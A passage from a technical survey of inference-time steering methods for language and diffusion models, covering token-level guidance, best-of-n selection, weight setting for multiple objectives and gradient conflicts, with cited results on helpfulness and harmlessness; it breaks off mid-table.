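COLD must still convert the soft scores into text. Picking the highest-scoring token at each position gives clumsy sentences, because the other terms have reduced fluency. COLD therefore works from left to right, takes the language model's $k$ most likely tokens at each position, and picks the one with the highest soft score. The convergence result doesn't cover this last step, so the finished text is not an exact sample from the target.

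Qin and colleagues tested COLD on keyword and story tasks, not on safety. For filling in the middle of a story, human raters gave COLD 2.96 for overall coherence, compared with 2.70 for ordinary generation from the opening alone. They rated COLD slightly lower than ordinary generation on grammar, at 4.44 against 4.57.

MuCoLa, the method of Kumar and colleagues, makes the soft tokens smaller by representing each position with an embedding, the list of numbers that the network uses internally for a token. In GPT-2 Large, which they steered for toxicity and sentiment, this takes 1,280 numbers per position instead of about 50,000. After every step, MuCoLa moves each embedding to the nearest one that belongs to a real token. Kumar and colleagues found that without this correction most low-energy solutions were garbled text, similar to an image that satisfies a classifier without a change in content.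 MuCoLa also adjusts the weights on its energy terms during sampling until every term passes a threshold.

These samplers accept any differentiable term in principle, but MuCoLa's terms must use the same embeddings as the generator, so Kumar and colleagues had to retrain their classifier with GPT-2's embeddings. MuCoLa also needs the length of the text in advance and up to 250 passes over it, which makes it a poor fit for a chatbot that streams its replies.

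### Adding a score to each candidate token

The second route leaves the network's internals alone and edits its output. The developer adds a weighted score to the log-probability of each candidate token $v$:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log p(v \mid \text{prefix}) + w\, r(\text{prefix} + v).$$

Here $\text{prefix} + v$ is the text so far with the candidate token $v$ appended. Exponentiating and renormalising gives a probability proportional to $p(v \mid \text{prefix})\, e^{w r}$, which is the tilted distribution applied to a single token. The methods differ in how they obtain $r$.

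A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, so running a classifier on every candidate takes a lot of compute. *GeDi* (2020) avoids this with a second, smaller language model that has learned to generate text with a given label. It runs with a wanted label $c$, such as "non-toxic", and with the opposite label $\bar c$. If the two labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(x \mid c) + P(x \mid \bar c)}.$$

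A language model gives a probability for every possible next token in one run, so two runs of the small model are enough to score the whole vocabulary. GeDi also divides the log-probabilities by the length of the text, which makes it more reliable on texts of different lengths.

*DExperts* (2021) uses two small language models, an "expert" trained on the wanted kind of text and an "anti-expert" trained on the unwanted kind. For each token, it subtracts the anti-expert's score from the expert's and adds the result to the frozen model's score. If the anti-expert scores an insult much higher than the expert does, the insult becomes less likely. Generation takes two to three times as long as without steering, and *DExperts* reports that it and GeDi are both about 100 times faster than PPLM.

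FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) returns to using a classifier, but trains it to predict the label of the finished text from every prefix of that text. A harmless opening that usually leads to abuse therefore gets a poor score before the abuse appears.

The published results for these older systems are probably too favourable. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) tested 12 systems, including PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, with the same prompts and processing. It averaged over three classifiers because a single one can be misleading. Most results were worse than the original papers had reported. The comparison covered sentiment, topic and keywords but not toxicity, so it does not directly test the safety claims.

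### Why the score must predict the future

Which $r$ would make the token rule exact? Summing the tilted distribution over every way a text could continue gives the answer:

$$p'(v \mid \text{prefix}) \propto p(v \mid \text{prefix})\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,w\, r(x)} \,\big|\, \text{prefix} + v\big].$$

The correct score for a candidate is therefore the logarithm of the average multiplier over the finished texts $x$ that could follow it. Exact guidance of a diffusion model needs the same quantity.

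Suppose the classifier gives −1 to a toxic reply and 0 to any other, its weight is 3, and two next tokens are equally likely. Half of all replies end up toxic after token A, but only 5% do after token B. Neither token is offensive by itself, so scoring only the current prefix leaves the odds at 50:50. Steering then starts only when the sentence is already heading towards an insult and few natural continuations avoid it. The exact rule multiplies the probability of A by 0.52 and that of B by 0.95, which gives A a 36% chance after normalization.

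Many practical methods use the average future score instead of the average multiplier. Controlled decoding (Mudgal and colleagues, 2023) trains a value model, a network that predicts the finished text's average score from a prefix. In the example, the average is −0.5 after A and −0.05 after B, and using these values cuts A's chance to 21%. These averages are calculated as if the rest of the reply were unsteered, so they leave out the effect of later steering, which would move many of the replies that begin with A away from low scores.

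Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, compared several choices of $r$ on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. ARGS applies a reward model for finished responses to unfinished ones. PARGS trains a reward model on prefixes but assumes that if people preferred one response to another, they would also have preferred its opening. Controlled decoding gave the best results of the three, which they attribute to its prediction of future reward. On 1,024 prompts, however, all three methods on Llama scored below the unsteered model for helpfulness under the paper's reward model, although the steered replies were less harmful.

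### GenARM and MAVIS

A value model, like a classifier, takes a lot of computation because it has to score the candidates one by one. GenARM (Xu et al., 2025) uses GeDi's solution, a reward model that is itself a language model and scores every candidate for the next token in a single pass. For several objectives, GenARM trains one reward model for each and adds up their weighted scores. Its successor, PARM, uses a single reward model that takes the weights as input, but developers have to retrain it whenever they add an objective.

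*MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the number of candidates, scoring only the $k$ most likely at each token. Each objective has a small value model, built from the compact language model TinyLlama, that scores every candidate. MAVIS then multiplies each candidate's probability by the exponential of the weighted sum of its scores.

To train a value model, Carleton and colleagues have the frozen model start a reply and branch at random points, forming a tree of replies. A reward model scores the finished replies at the tips, and each branching point gets the average score of the tips beyond it. The value model learns to predict these scores. The steered model then generates new trees, and the value model trains again on those. This repetition addresses the weakness of controlled decoding, because the predictions now account for steering in the rest of the reply.

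Carleton and colleagues tested MAVIS on Llama-2 7B and 13B and on Alpaca 7B. They first fine-tuned the Llama models to answer in the right format, then froze them. The objectives were helpfulness, harmlessness and humour for dialogue, and quality and factual consistency for summaries. On 100 test prompts per dataset, MAVIS gave better combinations of average rewards than two methods that fine-tune one model per objective and then merge the models' weights (Rewarded Soups) or their predictions (MOD). It matched or exceeded models that had been fine-tuned for one weighting of the objectives.

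However, Carleton and colleagues continued the training rounds until MAVIS had a higher average reward on the test prompts than the competing methods, at a similar or lower KL divergence. Its lead in reward therefore partly results from the stopping rule. A separate judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, provides a more independent check. When helpfulness and harmlessness were weighted equally, it preferred MAVIS to Rewarded Soups in 62% to 67.5% of comparisons and to MOD in 56.5% to 59.5%. With each objective pursued alone, MAVIS achieved 36% more helpfulness reward and 22% more harmlessness reward than PARM, but with equal weights the judge preferred it only 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie on 100 prompts.

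Carleton and colleagues acknowledge that training the value models is more complex than fine-tuning one model per objective and may take longer, even though steering is supposed to avoid the effort of fine-tuning. The advantage is that an operator can then change the weights without further training.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n scores only complete replies, which avoids the problem of scoring an unfinished prefix. The score doesn't need a gradient, so it could come from a program that runs generated code.

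The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula. Rank all possible replies by score, and let $u$ be the share of the base distribution that scores below a given reply. A single unsteered reply is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ replies has rank $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ must all fall below it. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a reply at rank $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$, and

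$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(n u^{n-1})\big] = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

since the average of $\log u$ for the winning reply is $-1/n$. For $n = 16$, this is $2.77 - 0.94 \approx 1.84$ nats.

The formula is exact if no two replies have the same score, and otherwise it is an upper bound, which can be loose. For example, the invented chatbot's replies are toxic 20% of the time. If the classifier gives only the scores −1 and 0, best-of-16 almost always returns a random non-toxic reply. The divergence is then $\log(1/0.8)$, or 0.22 nats, far below the formula's 1.84.

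At 1.84 nats, the general inequality from the first section gives almost no protection, since it allows the probability of any property to change by up to 96 percentage points. Best-of-n has a tighter bound, because the returned reply can have a property only if at least one of the $n$ samples had it. If the property's base probability is $q$, steering can therefore raise it to at most $1-(1-q)^n$. For example, if 1% of unsteered replies contain a slur, at most 15% of best-of-16 replies can, however badly the score is designed. Best-of-n can still overoptimise the score, since the winner is often a reply whose score is too high.

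Best-of-n comes close to the tilted distribution when the scores of unsteered replies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a case Khalaf and colleagues analyse. The average score of a best-of-16 reply is then 0.941, and an exact tilt with the same average has a divergence of 1.833 nats from the unsteered model, only 0.002 less than best-of-16. The difference can be larger when the scores are spread unevenly, because best-of-n uses only their ranking and ignores how far apart they are.

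Best-of-n is poorly suited to strong steering because the divergence grows only logarithmically with $n$. Each additional nat requires almost three times as many samples, and reaching 5 nats requires about 400. If the wanted behaviour is very rare, selection alone is impractical.

Soft best-of-n makes the choice less extreme. It again draws $n$ replies, but returns reply $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}},$$

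where $r_i$ is its score and $\lambda$ acts as the weight. With $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed $\lambda$, a larger $n$ brings the result closer to the tilted distribution. With the chatbot and a weight of 3, the exact tilt leaves 1.2% of replies toxic. Soft best-of-n with four samples leaves 1.9%, and ordinary best-of-4 leaves 0.16%, so the ordinary version steers harder than the weight asks for.

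### Choosing a route

| Route | Access needed | Cost during generation | Closeness to the tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients on hidden states | Weights and internal activations | 3 to 10 gradient steps per token | No guarantee, although a KL penalty limits the shift |
| Energy-based sampling | Weights and embeddings | Up to 250 passes over the whole text in MuCoLa | Theory covers the soft text but not its conversion to tokens |
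| Scores added to tokens | Next-token probabilities | One or more scoring models at every token | Exact only if the score is the logarithm of the average future multiplier |
| Best-of-n and soft best-of-n | Finished replies | $n$ replies instead of one | Close when the scores are evenly spread, but $n$ limits the strength |

Customers of a closed model can often use only the option in the last row, while a company that runs its own model can choose among all four based on cost and quality.

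The most direct evidence on quality favours selecting samples. In Chittepu and colleagues' tests on Llama, best-of-n gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the steering methods, as measured by reward and cost models, though a model fine-tuned for safety did better. The researchers had to reimplement controlled decoding because its code was not available, which may have put that method at a disadvantage.

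All the steered models in these experiments are small, from 345 million to 13 billion parameters. A larger model may follow a plain instruction well enough to make some of these steering methods unnecessary, and it is unclear from these experiments whether steering would still add anything.

### Swiss-Knife

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) combines selection with stepwise generation. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, drafts seven candidates for the next step of the reply. Three scorers rate them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the system picks one, and drafting continues from there. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, this system can correct course within a reply.

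Each scorer is an adapter, a small removable set of extra parameters for the frozen Qwen2.5-7B. Its score is the average logarithm of how much more likely the candidate becomes with the adapter attached. Swiss-Knife rescales each scorer's results to the same mean and spread before weighting them. It then compares the candidates in pairs over five rounds, gives a win less weight when the scorers are uncertain, and picks the winner at random, favouring the highest-rated candidates.

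Karmakar and colleagues tested seven settings of the weights on 120 prompts each. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge the replies and combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which a single bad score pulls down sharply.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Unsteered | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
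| Best-of-n | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

The "strongest baseline" that Swiss-Knife beats is the unsteered model, which outperformed the other four methods. MOD achieved the highest safety score by refusing two thirds of the prompts. Swiss-Knife gained most in quality but was slightly less safe than the unsteered model.

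Some of Swiss-Knife's improvement in quality may come from using a different model rather than from steering. Its text comes from an instruction-tuned 3B drafting model, whereas the unsteered baseline is the frozen 7B model. The comparison does not include the drafting model on its own, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from steering.

The weights also had little effect. Across the seven settings, Swiss-Knife's harmonic mean varied by 0.028, while that of the unsteered model, which does not use the weights, varied by 0.030. With all the weight on honesty, the honesty score was 0.649, lower than the 0.694 in two mixed settings. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge this weak control. The judge's ratings may have obscured part of the effect. When Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate replies, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13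 for dedicated scoring models.

The rescaling step has clearer support. Before rescaling, the harmlessness scores varied about six times as much as the honesty scores, so equal weights would have given honesty only 9% of the influence. On half of the prompts, switching off rescaling throughout the system cut the harmonic mean from 0.741 to 0.524, and honesty fell the most.

Swiss-Knife swaps adapters in 0.05 milliseconds but generates only 2.13 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the unsteered model. A 300-token reply therefore takes about 140 seconds instead of 12.

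## How the weights are set

In the formula for the tilted distribution, the weights are known, but in practice someone has to find them. This is difficult partly because the terms come in different units, so terms with equal weights can have unequal influence. Suppose a motion planner adds a squared distance error to a classifier's log-probability, each with a weight of 1. If a programmer switches the distance from metres to centimetres, the error becomes 10,000 times as large and the classifier hardly affects the result.

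### Putting the terms on a common scale

For scores of finished outputs, the simplest remedy is to standardise each one. The developer scores a sample of outputs, then subtracts the mean $m_i$ and divides by the standard deviation $s_i$:

$$\tilde r_i(x) = \frac{r_i(x) - m_i}{s_i}.$$

Subtracting the mean does not change the tilted distribution, because it multiplies every probability by the same constant, which $Z$ cancels. Dividing by $s_i$ changes the effective weight from $w_i$ to $w_i/s_i$, which is the rescaling Swiss-Knife depended on.

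However, the result depends on the sample. The invented chatbot gives toxic replies 20% of the time and its classifier scores them −1, so the standard deviation is 0.4. A standardised weight of 1 is then a raw weight of 2.5, which multiplies the probability of each toxic reply by 0.08. If the developer had used milder prompts, with 1% toxic replies, the standard deviation would be 0.1. The same standardised weight would then be a raw weight of 10, which would multiply the probability by about 0.00004.

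Image guidance adds gradients, so the sizes of the gradients matter too. De Lambilly and colleagues found that the gradients of off-the-shelf loss functions differed in order of magnitude from the crystal generator's own direction. They also wanted users to be able to add new losses in any unit. Their solution was to normalise the gradient. In its basic form, this replaces the push $w\,g$ with

$$w\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert},$$

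so that $w$ alone determines its length. The disadvantage is that a normalised push is as long when the term is almost satisfied as when it is badly violated, so the sample can overshoot unless $w$ shrinks towards the end. The effective weight, $w/\lVert g\rVert$, also differs from sample to sample, which means the sampler no longer aims at one fixed tilted distribution.

The influence of even a single term can change during a run. Lee and Lee derived upper bounds on the size of the guidance gradient. For a network that predicts noise, the bound is proportional to $1/a$, where $a$ is the fraction of clean image in the sample, so it is 20 times higher when the sample is 5% clean image than at the end of the run. For a network that predicts velocity, the bound stays constant. These bounds are not measured gradient sizes, but they show why a weight tuned on one generator may not suit another.

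### Searching by hand

Once the scales are comparable, developers usually choose the weights by trial and error. They generate outputs for a validation set at several weights, measure them, and keep the best setting. In an example from *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models* (Barthakur, Niepert and Chamon, 2026), a diffusion model had ten steps to fill a missing square in a noisy photograph of a face. At 0.15, the best constant weight in the search, it produced a plausible face but not the right one. At 2.0, it produced saturated artefacts and matched the visible part of the photograph no better.

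A grid search soon becomes impractical with several terms, since ten values for each of five weights give 100,000 combinations. The developer also has to choose a metric for comparing the results. *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (Galashov, Pokle and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a text-to-image model with 1.05 billion parameters. Without extra guidance, the model had an FID of 24.74 and a CLIP score of 0.278. With a constant classifier-free guidance weight of 7.5, FID worsened to 31.2 while the CLIP score improved to 0.306, so the choice between these two settings depends on which metric the developer uses.

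Weights chosen using a validation set may also be wrong once users send different prompts, as Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*.

### Weights that change during generation

A weight can also vary from step to step. The simplest schedules raise or lower it steadily, or save computation by applying guidance only at, for example, every tenth step. Limited-interval guidance, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the extra guidance only in the middle of the run. Galashov and colleagues compared it with a constant weight on small ImageNet images, tuning each by grid search. FID was 4.46 without extra guidance, 2.40 with the constant weight and 2.11 with the interval.

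No single schedule shape works for every task. Barthakur and colleagues tested schedules at 50 steps on two tasks, sharpening low-resolution photographs of faces and solving the Poisson equation from measurements at about 3% of the points.

| Schedule | Faces: perceptual distance from the true photograph | Poisson equation: error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.409 | 19.3% |
| Linear increase | 0.224 | 27.6% |
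| Linear decrease | 0.521 | 10.3% |
| Learned | 0.222 | 5.8% |

The increasing schedule was nearly as good as the learned one for faces and the worst of the four for the equation.

The LEEGS method learns a separate weight for every step. It runs the whole guided sampler on a training example, adds up the error term at each step's clean estimate, and backpropagates through the run to find how each weight affected the total. It then adjusts the weights and sets any negative ones to zero. The total includes every step because the error of the finished output alone would give too weak a signal for the early steps. An approximation that leaves out second derivatives of the network reduces the computation about fourfold. Thirty examples are enough, but each task needs its own training. A schedule learned for a short run can be interpolated and rescaled for a longer one.

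LEEGS did not always have the lowest error. On one problem about flow through porous material, its error at 50 steps was 17.8%, compared with 14.1% for the decreasing schedule and 15.6% for a constant weight, though the constant-weight result came from a sampler that calls the network twice per step.

Learning the weights can also lead to overoptimisation. In a 100-step run on the face-sharpening task, the images began to diverge from the true photographs as training lowered the error term. Barthakur and colleagues prevented this by penalising the squared size of the weights or by stopping the training early. Either way, the developer still chooses the balance between the error term and realism, and there is no guarantee about the true property. In the test that steers towards a particular person's face, the same network supplies the guidance and measures the resemblance.

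Galashov and colleagues also let the weight depend on the prompt. A small network receives the prompt, the current noise level and the next noise level, and returns a classifier-free guidance weight. To train it, they add noise to real captioned images, let the guided generator remove some of it, and compare the results with the same images at that lower noise level. The network is trained to choose weights that make the two distributions as similar as possible. This requires captioned training images, but it fits the weights to real data rather than to a classifier's scores.

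The learned weights varied widely. On ImageNet, the network gave the class "prairie chicken" no extra guidance and "paintbrush" the most. FID fell to 1.99, slightly better than the 2.11 of the best interval. The gain was larger for text-to-image generation, where FID fell to 18.01, but the CLIP score was 0.295, below the 0.306 that constant guidance achieved. Galashov and colleagues then added the CLIP score to the training objective as a reward. This raised the CLIP score to 0.306, but it also raised FID to 28.37, which erased most of the FID improvement. Someone still had to set the reward's weight in this objective, which was 100,000, instead of setting the guidance weight directly.

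### What a weighted sum cannot select

Better tuning doesn't help if the wanted output is one that no weighting selects. Suppose a language model has produced three candidate replies:

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Many people would choose C, which scores 0.45 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, since A is harmful (1 and 0) and B is useless (0 and 1). If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1-w$, the weighted sum is $w$ for A, $1-w$ for B, and 0.45 for C. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so C never wins. Neither A nor B is better than C on both measures, but on a graph of the two scores C lies below the straight line from A to B, and no choice of weights gives a point there the highest sum.

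Two other rules do select C. A max-min rule ranks each candidate by its lower score, which is 0 for A and B and 0.45 for C. The other rule requires a harmlessness score of at least 0.4, which eliminates A, and then selects C over B because C is more helpful.

This difficulty is specific to picking the maximum, because sampling from the tilted distribution still returns C sometimes. If the three replies are equally likely to begin with and both weights are 1.5, C comes up 30% of the time. This falls to 10% when both weights are 15 and to 0.3% when both are 50, so the problem returns under strong steering.

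A system that returns A and B equally often averages 0.5 on each score, which beats C on both. Any method that optimises average scores may therefore select a mixture of harmful and useless replies over a consistent compromise.

### Setting a budget for harm

A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than how many points of helpfulness a point of harm is worth. Chittepu and colleagues start from such a limit and calculate the weight from it. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), uses a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm. The developer sets a budget $\tau$, and the goal is to

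$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_q[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_q[c] \le \tau.$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to charge a price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. For a fixed $\lambda$, the best distribution is the tilted one,

$$q_\lambda(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x) - \lambda c(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

so helpfulness has a weight of $1/\beta$ and cost a weight of $-\lambda/\beta$. As $\lambda$ rises, the average cost changes at a rate of $-\mathrm{Var}(c)/\beta$, averaged over prompts. A variance is never negative, so the cost can only fall or stay the same, and a binary search can find the right price:

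1. The frozen model writes 20 replies to each of 2,000 calibration prompts, and the two models score them.
2. For a trial value of $\lambda$, each reply gets a share proportional to $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$ among the 20 replies to its prompt. These shares give an estimate of the average cost under $q_\lambda$.
3. If the cost is over budget, the search raises $\lambda$, and otherwise it lowers it. The same replies serve for every trial.
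4. The final score, $r - \lambda c$, goes to best-of-n or another steering method.

Chittepu and colleagues varied the budget for Llama-3.2-3B with best-of-20. Lower costs mean less harm.

| Budget $\tau$ | Calculated $\lambda$ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | |

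The method met every feasible budget. $\lambda$ also rises sharply when a budget is close to the limit of what the model can reach. Tightening the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 raises $\lambda$ tenfold but lowers the constrained quantity by only 0.14. A developer who tuned the weight by hand could easily miss this warning sign, or keep raising the weight to reach a target that this model can't meet.

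The budget is in the cost model's own units, though, so its value has no meaning outside them. Chittepu and colleagues set it at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen because the two models started from different levels of cost. In practice, the developer chooses an improvement over the existing model, not an absolute standard of safety.

They call the method exact for samplers that choose among whole replies and a heuristic for methods that steer each token. Best-of-n only approximates the tilted distribution, so calling the method exact is a little generous even for whole replies, although the errors in the table are on the safe side. They also prove that the estimated $\lambda$ approaches the correct one as the calibration set grows. The error bound contains the factor $e^{4(R+\Lambda C)/\beta}$, where $R$ and $C$ are the largest possible reward and cost and $\Lambda$ is the largest $\lambda$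 in the search. Even if $(R+\Lambda C)/\beta$ were only 1, the part of the bound due to using 20 replies per prompt would be nearly eight times the largest possible cost. The binary search seems to work much better than the theorem guarantees.

At best, the guarantee covers the average cost that the cost model assigns to responses to prompts like those in the calibration set. For users whose prompts differ, Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating $\lambda$ on many random resamples of the calibration prompts and using one of the higher values, but they have not analysed this precaution. It is also uncertain whether actual harm falls as much as the cost model's score. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-n hardly changed with $\lambda$. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression. That is plausible, but the ratings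 could also have hardly changed because the real effect was small.

A floor on average harmlessness also does little to constrain any single reply. If the three candidates were the only options and there were no KL penalty, a floor of 0.4 would allow a system to return A 60% of the time and B 40%. This mix would be more helpful on average than C, but most of the replies would be harmful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on expected cost can miss rare, severe failures. Rejecting every reply below the floor would prevent both problems, but only for harms that the cost model detects, and sometimes no candidate would pass.

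### Weights that follow the lowest score

Son and colleagues remove the choice of weights altogether. Their method, Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), looks for the distribution whose worst objective is as good as possible:

$$\max_q\,\min_w\;\; \lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Here $V_g(q)$ is the predicted final score on objective $g$, and the weights $w_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The inner minimisation puts the weight on whichever objective is doing worst. Because the expression is concave in $q$ and linear in $w$, the order of the two operations can be reversed, and the weights then solve a small convex problem:

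$$w^* = \arg\min_w\; \log \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(x)\Big)\Big].$$

RMOD sets the weights repeatedly as it generates text. In the main experiments, the frozen model is the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which proposes 16 candidates for the next block of 16 tokens. A value model predicts each candidate's final score on every objective. The weights start equal, and repeated updates shift weight towards the objectives with low predicted scores. RMOD then keeps the candidate with the highest weighted sum of predicted scores and moves on to the next block. A small $\lambda$ leaves the weights nearly equal, while a large one puts almost all the weight on a single objective.

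Because this last selection step maximises a weighted sum, RMOD would pick A or B from the three candidates in the earlier example, never C. RMOD applies its max-min rule to average scores over a distribution, not to each candidate separately, and on those averages a mix of A and B beats C. It can still balance a long reply by favouring harmlessness in one block and helpfulness in the next.

The operator supplies no preferences, but the developer still influences the trade-off by choosing and scaling the objectives. Max-min rules are more sensitive to scale than weighted sums. Adding 5 to every helpfulness score does not change a tilted distribution with fixed weights, but under a max-min rule it can stop helpfulness from ever being the worst objective.

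RMOD needs a reward model for each objective, plus 4 to 16 sampled replies per training prompt to train the value models. Its optimality result holds for the predicted scores, which assume that the rest of the reply is unsteered. On a dataset with five objectives, RMOD raised the safety score, the lowest of the five, while equal weights lowered it and raised the others. RMOD's advantage was much smaller when GPT-4o rated replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. The lower of RMOD's two ratings beat the lower of the unsteered model's two on 59.1% of prompts, compared with 57.6% for equal weights. With 1,024 test prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

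Steering with recalculated weights takes only 4.5% longer than comparable steering with fixed weights, but both take about ten times as long as generating without steering.

### Objectives as players in a game

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, borrow a model from economics in which several principals pay one agent, such as a sales representative who earns commission from several manufacturers. In their method, CAGE, the language model is the agent and each objective is a principal. The user gives objective $j$ a weight $w^j$, and a reward model gives candidate token $i$ a score $q_i^j$. The objective then offers a payment $y_i^j$ between 0 and $w^j q_i^j$ for that token. The total payment $Y_i$ determines the new token probabilities:

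$$\pi_i \propto p_i\, e^{Y_i/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is now the strength of the pull towards the frozen model. Each objective's payoff is the average of $w^j q_i^j - y_i^j$ under these probabilities, or the value it receives minus what it pays. For every token of the reply, CAGE considers the 50 most likely candidates. It calculates the best payments for each objective while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the payments settle.

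Chen and colleagues present the game as an alternative to collapsing conflicting objectives into one score, but their analysis makes the difference look smaller. They prove that the resulting probabilities maximise the user's weighted sum minus two penalties. One is a KL penalty multiplied by the number of objectives. The other grows as any candidate's probability falls far below its original level, which preserves variety. The user still chooses the trade-off, and CAGE changes how strongly the probabilities are held to the frozen model's. If A, B and C were equally likely at first, C would keep some probability but would never be the most likely choice.

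Chen and colleagues tested CAGE with two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, on 1,000 prompts for Alpaca-7B. They measured hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that a method's results cover as the weights vary. CAGE scored 261, compared with 111 for GenARM, which adds the weighted scores directly. With three objectives on Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAGE's lead was much smaller, at 7.26 to 7.17. The main comparisons don't include a plain weighted sum with CAGE's two penalties, so it is hard to tell how much of the large gain with two objectives comes from the game and how much from different regularisation.

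In the two-objective test, the same two reward models supplied the initial scores and judged the finished replies, so the gain is in the proxy reward. CAGE's guarantees concern the game itself. The equilibrium probabilities are unique, and a theorem shows that small errors in the scores change them only slightly if $\tau$ is large. With 50 candidates and two objectives, $\tau$ must be at least about two million times $R$, a bound on the gap between the objectives' weighted scores and their payments. Chen and colleagues used a $\tau$ of 0.1, so the theorem almost certainly does not cover their experiments.

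## What happens when the terms conflict

Weights control how strongly each term affects the sample, but not in which direction. In image and motion generators, every term adds a gradient at each step, and two gradients can oppose each other however carefully the developer sets the weights. The sample can then move a long way without either score improving much.

### The angle between two gradients

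A small step $s$ raises a term's score by about $g \cdot s$, where $g$ is the term's gradient. Whether two terms help or hinder each other therefore depends on the angle $\phi$ between their gradients:

$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Two terms conflict when the cosine is negative, because a step along one term's gradient then lowers the other term's score.

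For example, two terms might have gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.8, 0.6)$. Both have length 1, and their cosine is −0.8, an angle of 143 degrees. A step along either gradient alone would raise its own score by 1, but a step along their sum, $(0.2, 0.6)$, raises each score by only 0.2. The sum still has a length of 0.63, so the sample moves almost two thirds as far as it would under a single term and undergoes most of the disturbance.

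A common remedy is PCGrad, which comes from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) and was designed for training one network on several tasks. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\, g_2,$$

and likewise for $g_2$. In the example, $g_1'$ is $(0.36, 0.48)$ and $g_2'$ is $(0, 0.6)$. They add up to $(0.36, 1.08)$, which raises each score by 0.36 instead of 0.2.

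However, $(0.36, 1.08)$ is just $(0.2, 0.6)$ multiplied by 1.8. For any two conflicting gradients of equal length, the algebra gives

$$g_1' + g_2' = (1-\cos\phi)\,(g_1+g_2),$$

so PCGrad leaves the direction unchanged and makes the push stronger. A developer could get the same result by turning up the guidance strength wherever the terms conflict.

PCGrad does change the direction when one gradient is longer. If $g_2$ were three times as long, the plain sum would be $(-1.4, 1.8)$ and the first score would fall. PCGrad gives $(0.36, 2.28)$, which raises both scores. With two terms, a small enough PCGrad step makes neither score worse, but it can still push the sample somewhere the generator never learned.

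### Steering away from several harms

Safe Latent Diffusion puts its 20 unsafe words in a single list. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a longer list is safer by sorting the words into seven categories and steering away from one category, two, or all seven.

They used 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts. A nudity detector judged the images from the sexual prompts, and Q16, a general classifier for harmful images, judged those from the violent prompts. They repeated the test with SAFREE, which removes unsafe components from the prompt's embedding, and with Safe Latent Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 3. The table gives the percentage of harmful images.

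| Steering away from | Safe Latent Diffusion on SD 1.5: sexual prompts | Violent prompts | SAFREE on SD 1.5: sexual prompts | Violent prompts | Safe Latent Diffusion on SD 3: sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 52.8 | 67.2 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
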